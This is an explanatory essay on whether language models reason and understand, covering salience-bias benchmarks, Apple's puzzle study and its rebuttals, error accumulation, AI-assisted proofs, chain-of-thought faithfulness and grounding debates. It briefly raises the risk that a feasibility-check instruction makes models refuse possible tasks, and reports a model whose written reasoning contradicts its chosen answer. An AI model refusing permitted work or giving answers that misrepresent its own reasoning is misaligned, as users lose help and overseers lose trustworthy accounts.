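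Neither study included an errand for which walking was the right answer, so the STAR prompt might have made the model more likely to recommend driving in general. Li and colleagues used their pairs of questions to test three other instructions on four models. One instruction told the model to list the conditions needed to reach the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to break the goal into steps raised it by only 0.04.

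Another instruction told models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. It made DeepSeek-R1 choose the more demanding option 31 percentage points more often on questions that didn't require it, and did not help on questions that did. Researchers who tested only questions like the car wash one, which requires that option, would have missed the harm.

### Salience bias

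In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) use the term "salience bias" for a model's tendency to rely on prominent but irrelevant details, such as a distance or a price, and overlook a condition that the task depends on. Models make related mistakes when an arithmetic problem contains an irrelevant clause. The researchers' SaliTrap benchmark, published in July 2026, contains 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that suggest a calculation.

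A model avoided the trap if it pointed out the problem and did not carry on with the task. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did so on 54.8% of the requests, and eight models on less than 30%. This table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed the problem but complied | Did not raise the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
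| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 59.0% |

Wu and colleagues write that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap, but their formula leaves out the replies in which it recognised the trap and refused. With those replies included, the table gives 44.0 / (44.0 + 27.1), or about 62%.

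These rates do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers tried draft requests on a strong model, kept those it failed, and rewrote those it handled too easily. They also report no results for people. Comparing the requests with each other is more informative. The models avoided the trap less often when a request contained more irrelevant numbers.

To find out whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge, Wu and colleagues went back to cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When asked only about the underlying fact, all four answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This supports the researchers' view that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. But the models had already noticed the problem in these cases, so the result may not hold for requests where they never raised it.

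Adding an instruction to first check whether the task was possible helped two models avoid a much larger share of the traps. Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so the test can't show whether the instruction would also make the models refuse possible tasks.

### Newer models and a famous question

In May 2026, the blogger chorrocks tested a reworded version of the question in consumer chat products (*The Carwash Test, Part II*). In this version, the car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet away. The models failed in 21 of 51 runs. With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With it on, all of them except GPT-5.4 were right. Claude Opus 4.7 was right when it could adjust its own amount of reasoning. Grok 4.3 was wrong in its automatic mode and right in its other two modes.

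The IBM scientist Chris Hay had also observed that the models that failed were usually small or had reasoning switched off. But Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in all three of its modes, including extended reasoning. Each result comes from only one run, and Opper's survey showed that single runs can be misleading.

By then the question was famous, and models may have learned the answer from articles about it. Danilevsky told IBM that people could no longer use it to catch models out because "It's been learned". In Opper's undated poll, *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, all six models chose to take the car. Perplexity's Sonar Pro supported its answer by describing the car wash test and naming models that had passed it. Sonar Pro can search the web, so its response is not evidence that it would have reached that answer by itself. The poll also offered "take my car" instead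 of "drive", which may have drawn attention to the car.

In another poll that seems to have used the original wording, Opper found that GPT-5.2 chose to drive, although it had been wrong all ten times in February. Kimi K2.5 still recommended walking. When a further poll changed the wording, GPT-5.4 recommended a five-minute walk while three other models recommended driving, according to Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*.

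Because the car wash question is now famous, a model may have learned the right answer from an article, so giving that answer is now weak evidence that the model can identify an unstated requirement. But a wrong answer is still informative, perhaps more so than before, because the model had a chance to learn the right one.

Less familiar questions of the same kind avoid some of this difficulty. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered all of Li and colleagues' questions about objects that had to be at the destination. Memorising the car wash answer alone would not easily explain this result. GPT-5.4 failed more than half the time. The tests do not cover the models released in the autumn, which may also have trained on the new questions, since the researchers are making all 100 pairs public.

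## The dispute over reasoning and understanding

People who disagree about whether language models reason are often answering different questions. Some ask whether a model reaches its correct answers by a general method, one that works for every problem of the same kind. Others ask whether the chain of thought a model writes is the method it uses, or only text it generates while producing an answer. Linguists and philosophers more often ask whether a model understands the words. These questions can have different answers for the same system. For example, a pocket calculator adds by a general method, but it shows no working, and hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers.

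### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models that drew far more attention than the company's work on school arithmetic. The study used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

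In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping red and blue checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, compared DeepSeek-R1 with V3, and tested o3-mini. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole solution wrong. The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell almost to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Including an algorithm for the puzzle in the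 prompt did not help.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included such puzzles and counted the models' attempts as failures. They later removed these puzzles, but the models had already mostly failed at three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only two pairs, even though the prompt contained a correct solution to that exact puzzle to illustrate the answer format.

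Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens, but a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models chose to stop early, since some wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But a model that stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list, and the models in Apple's study made wrong moves, typically around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten disks.

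When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. The models could evidently state the method, but this is weak evidence that they could have found it themselves, because the program is a common textbook exercise.

### How small errors add up

A solver with a perfectly general method can still fail on long puzzles if it occasionally slips. If each move is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is

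*q*^(2ⁿ − 1)

With sampling on, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time. This corresponds to a *q* of about 0.9933, or one mistake in 150 moves. The table shows how often it would solve puzzles of other sizes at the same error rate.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

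A steady error rate therefore looks like a sudden collapse. It would also produce the first mistake within 104 moves in half of all ten-disk attempts, which is close to what Apple found.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. The models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels, so that they could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

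Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that random sampling causes errors in long answers, because R1 also failed the eight-disk puzzle at temperature zero. But a model can make mistakes even without random sampling. There is also only one eight-disk puzzle, so repeating it at temperature zero provides little more evidence than a single attempt.

If the models already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and made slips in carrying it out, that would also explain why being given it did not help. Apple repeated the test with the checkers puzzle, which is less familiar, and again found no benefit. But the algorithm for that puzzle was a search that tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to do most of the work.

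Some of the results do not fit a steady error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, although the rules and the method are the same. It also solved the 31-move puzzle with five disks almost perfectly, yet usually went wrong by the fourth crossing of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, what the models had seen in training mattered more than the length of the solution, which is good evidence against their having a general method for puzzles of this kind.

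Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but the model still struggled with about eight or more disks. A shortage of space therefore cannot explain the difficulty, but slips still could, because they add up over many short answers as they do over one long one.

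In River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This puzzle can be solved in 197 crossings by repeating a simple pattern: two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back, so everyone stays with their own agent throughout. Gemini had the most trouble with puzzles that had four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle needs.

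Later work found the same drop in accuracy in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine families of puzzles, and likewise argues that mistakes compound as puzzles grow. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on circuits, which are long chains of exact symbolic operations. The models were right about 1% of the time on the longest circuits, but got 44 of 50 right when they could write and run code.

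Apple did not allow such tools, for the same reason a teacher may forbid software in a calculus exam. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model can do by itself. But a model that writes a correct program for an unfamiliar circuit has expressed a general method for it, even if it cannot carry out the method without running the program.

Inconsistent answers are evidence that a model does not apply a general method every time. They do not show that it lacks one, because a solver that has a general method but makes a mistake once in 150 moves will also succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Results that depend on irrelevant details, like GPT-4's on the Alice problem, are stronger evidence against a general method, because occasional mistakes can't produce them.

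### Proofs of open problems

Mathematical results from 2026 are a very different kind of evidence. In May, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It did so in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found by working with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

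Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed all the steps the next day with several checking programs. People must also check that the theorem in the code is the intended one, as *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the code as a proof of the classical conjecture.

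The models cannot have copied these proofs from their training data, because nobody had written them before. The proofs cannot be lucky guesses either, because a proof consists of its reasoning, and Lean rejects it if any step does not follow. A short answer, by contrast, can be right for a bad reason, as when Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving to the car wash because walking burns calories.

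But a proof does not show how it was found. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to a more promising one and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the result does not show what Claude would have done alone. The unit distance proof is better evidence of what a model can do alone. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model did not use a checker such as Lean, and that the whole point was that it reasoned as a human would.

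A checker also stops errors from adding up. If a program rejected every wrong move in the ten-disk puzzle and let the solver try again, a solver that made one mistake in 150 moves would finish after about seven extra tries. Without the program, it would fail 99.9% of the time. Someone who asks a chatbot an everyday question usually has no such program and takes the first answer.

Everyday questions also leave out assumptions that a theorem would state. The car wash question omits the deciding fact, that the car has to be at the car wash, and most of the models in Li and colleagues' distance test favoured walking a short way even when the errand required the car. We would expect a person who could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis to notice that fact, because in our experience the two abilities go together in people. By the keystone argument, we need separate evidence to expect the same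 of models. Likewise, a silly answer about a car wash is no reason to doubt a checked proof.

A correct proof does not necessarily help people understand the result, either. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but cannot explain why.

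### Does the written reasoning do the work?

Several experiments described in Quanta Magazine suggest that the content of a chain of thought is sometimes unimportant, even though it reads like a person's working. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced the correct traces (the intermediate text) for a formal reasoning task with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse. Models trained only on correct traces also sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct solution. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. A 2025 study of leading open models found that 30% to 60% of the steps had little effect on the answers to benchmark maths questions, and that removing half of the steps barely lowered the models' scores.

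Dots can help because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and later tokens can use the numbers computed in earlier passes, whatever the earlier tokens were. But a dot cannot put a result such as "4 × 24 = 96" in the text for later steps to use. We expect written results to matter when each step needs the result of the one before and there are more steps than the layers can handle in a single pass.

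The steps that researchers could delete without changing a model's answer may also have been repetitions. Given a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with two disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the three-move solution immediately, then went over it six more times. Deleting those repetitions would not change the answer, but this would not show that the first solution had no effect on it.

Most of the evidence that the reasoning text matters comes from harder problems. In Apple's tests, reasoning models beat ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, even when both could use the same number of tokens. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro had to plan how to reach blocks buried in towers. The amount of reasoning text grew in proportion to the number of steps, as one would expect if the model were using the text as working memory and going through the tower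 block by block.

Neither study altered the text to see whether the answer changed, so they are better evidence that writing helps than of why it helps. In some cases the link between the written reasoning and the answer is clear. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the River Crossing puzzle with two pairs, it first rejected several legal moves, then missed a real violation, labeled the solution "Perfect!", and copied the faulty list of moves from its reasoning into its final answer.

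Outside researchers can rarely run such experiments on the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The results about dots and deleted steps may not hold for the strongest models.

A mismatch between a model's chain of thought and its answer is evidence against the view that the model reaches its answer through that chain of thought. In Bao and colleagues' logic test, for example, DeepSeek-R1 often reasoned its way to "cannot be determined" and then chose the letter for a different answer. Different answers to reworded questions count neither for nor against this view, because a model could reason differently about each wording and still report its reasoning accurately.

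### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati offers a working hypothesis for why irrelevant traces can help. On this view, a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The model combines pieces of text that resemble parts of a solution. The chain of thought would make useful pieces more probable even if it didn't describe a line of reasoning, much as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory.

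The hypothesis would also explain why models have improved so much at mathematics and programming. A computer can check the results in both fields, so developers can reward a model for putting the pieces together correctly. Kambhampati calls the limit of this training's reach the "inference horizon" and thinks Apple's puzzles went past it.

Inconsistent answers are some evidence that models rely on approximate retrieval. If a model's success depends on how closely a problem resembles its training data, then rewording the problem or changing its numbers should sometimes change whether the model solves it, as happened with the Alice problem. But unclear questions and random slips would also produce inconsistent answers.

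A more serious weakness is that the hypothesis is hard to refute. Whenever a model solves something new, one can say that it retrieved material less similar to the problem. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it predicted which problems a model would fail. The block puzzles come close to such a test, because the researchers also disguised them to look unlike the familiar ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro still did well, which would be unexpected if it depended on superficial resemblance.

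Bubeck calls the Apple findings "wrong". He attributes them to a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete, and told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". He gave no scores for the newer models on the same puzzles, though he thought it would be interesting to revisit them. Other evidence makes his claim plausible. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes in Bao and colleagues' logic test, although that test's problems did not get larger. A short program can generate Apple's puzzles at any size, so rerunning them on the newer models would easily settle the question.

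Mitchell agrees that reasoning models work, but worries that they may be right for the wrong reasons. *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine podcast episode, illustrates this worry with Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and stopped when the questioner's posture changed, so his answers were right as long as the questioner knew them. Anyone who understood this method could have predicted when Hans would fail, and knowing a model's reasons would help people predict its failures in the same way.

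Bubeck finds it more productive to ask what models can do. That is enough for a proof in Lean, because anyone can check the result. Mitchell's worry has more force when a model gives medical advice, which a patient may be unable to check.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

The argument about understanding is older than reasoning models. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an extremely intelligent octopus that listens in on messages between two stranded people. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) summarise the story in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the octopus learns to predict the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the two. The deception fails when a good reply depends on connecting the words to circumstances the octopus cannot observe. For instance, if one person asks how to mend a raft with whatever is lying on the beach,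 the octopus cannot give a good answer because it has never seen a raft or a beach.

The argument behind the story is that meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. On this view, a model trained on text receives only the words, so it cannot learn the relation from any amount of text. The debate's term for this is a lack of grounding.

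Critics can reject the first step by defining meaning differently. They can also accept it but argue that the conclusion does not follow, since people write about what they see and do, and text therefore contains a lot of indirect information about the world. Bender and Koller's argument also does not cover models that train on images as well as text, as many current models do.

Inconsistent answers count neither for nor against this argument. An octopus that had never seen a raft could still be consistent, and people who can see and touch things often contradict themselves. The car wash question is not clearly the kind of case Bender and Koller had in mind, because text describes cars and car washes at length and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use the missing fact after a hint.

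### Formal and functional competence

Cognitive scientists led by Kyle Mahowald and Anna Ivanova divide language ability into two parts. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as which word orders are grammatical. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also draws on reasoning, general knowledge and awareness of what other people think. The division has a basis in the brain, since some people with severe damage to their language areas can no longer form sentences but can still do arithmetic.

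On this view, text prediction teaches formal competence very well but functional competence much less reliably. Listeners overestimate a model because the two occur together in ordinary conversation.

Inconsistent answers support the distinction, because models that contradict themselves rarely make grammatical errors. GPT-4o offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out" in a well-formed line of verse, and models gave fluent explanations for their wrong answers to the Alice problem. Functional competence may still be within reach of language models. Training on problems with checkable answers goes well beyond predicting text, and the proofs of 2026 required far more than good grammar.

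### The structure of the world in text

Some studies have examined whether models trained only on text represent aspects of the world. Colour is a good test because these models receive no visual input. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that such models recover part of the structure of human colour perception. For example, people see orange as closer to red than to blue, and a model could learn this from the way people write about colours.

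Freire and colleagues describe two similar results. A small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers changed this representation, the model's moves changed too, so the model was using it. Another study found that Llama 2 represented places and dates in an orderly way.

These findings weaken the claim that text contains only form, but they do not settle the dispute, because representing how colours relate to each other is different from experiencing red. Freire and colleagues add that reading information out of a model does not show that the model uses it properly, although the Othello experiment partly addresses this objection.

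Inconsistent answers neither support nor undermine these findings, because a model can represent something correctly and still fail to use it when a question is worded unhelpfully. If anything, the findings suggest that models give some wrong answers because they fail to use information they have, not because they lack it.

### The grounding gap

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, compared 21 models with people on abstract words such as "justice". In two experiments, the models listed whatever properties or situations came to mind for each word, as people had done in earlier studies. In the first experiment, the researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and associations with other words. For "justice", "a judge's robe" might go into the first category and "law" into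 the last.

They then calculated, for each category, how closely a model's shares correlated with people's across words, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In a third experiment, the models rated words directly on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or colour.

| Task | Best model | Agreement between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, 293 words | 0.38 | 0.97 |
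| Listing properties, 235 other words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rating 751 words on 14 scales | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The models listed too many word associations and too few feelings. Larger models were better at rating but not at listing. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover the human dimensions of meaning when asked about them, but otherwise do not use them as humans do.

The gap in the listing tasks is real, but the comparison exaggerates it. The human figures measure agreement between the averages of two groups, and averaging removes individual quirks. If any two people's answers correlated at 0.3, the averages of two groups of 20 would correlate at about 0.9, but one person's answers would correlate with a group's average at only about 0.5. A single model is arguably more like one person than like a group. Still, individual quirks can't fully explain the gap, because the models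 resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

A difference in associations is also not a mistake, since someone who thinks of law before relief when they hear "justice" may still use the word correctly. The study therefore measures how human a model's associations are, and contradictory answers to factual questions are not evidence for or against its result. But the gap between listing and rating resembles other failures. Llama 3.1 could say what a character knew and then fail to use this to predict the character's behaviour. In both cases, the models did much better when the prompt named what was relevant.

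### Meaning as relations between words

In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) argues that demands for grounding rest on a mistake about what language is. Borchmann follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything people say and write, with no hidden system behind it. On this view, most words get their meaning from other words. To use "justice" correctly, a model needs only to master how the word relates to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other terms. Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether this amounts to human understanding, and compares the question to asking whether a calculator knows what "1 + 2" means.

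The argument is persuasive for words such as "justice" and weaker for words such as "red". Mańczak accepted that definitions would be circular unless the meanings of some words were taken as given. People can learn those words by pointing and looking. Borchmann does not explain how a model trained only on text would learn them, and Bender and Koller could reply that this requires grounding.

A related theory, conceptual role semantics, defines a concept by the conclusions it supports. For example, part of what "dog" means is that every dog is an animal. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have applied this theory to language models. Freire and colleagues doubt that the theory fits these models, because the patterns inside a model may not resemble the inferences the theory describes.

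Inconsistent answers are evidence against the claim that a particular model has mastered the relations between words, but not against the theory that meaning lies in those relations. A model that says a person can breathe but a dentist cannot has failed to connect "dentist" with "person". Borchmann can accept this, since he regards language models as incomplete in practice but not broken in principle. He requires a model to master the logic of the text it learned from, rather than to have contact with the world. A model that defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it does not fully meet that requirement either.
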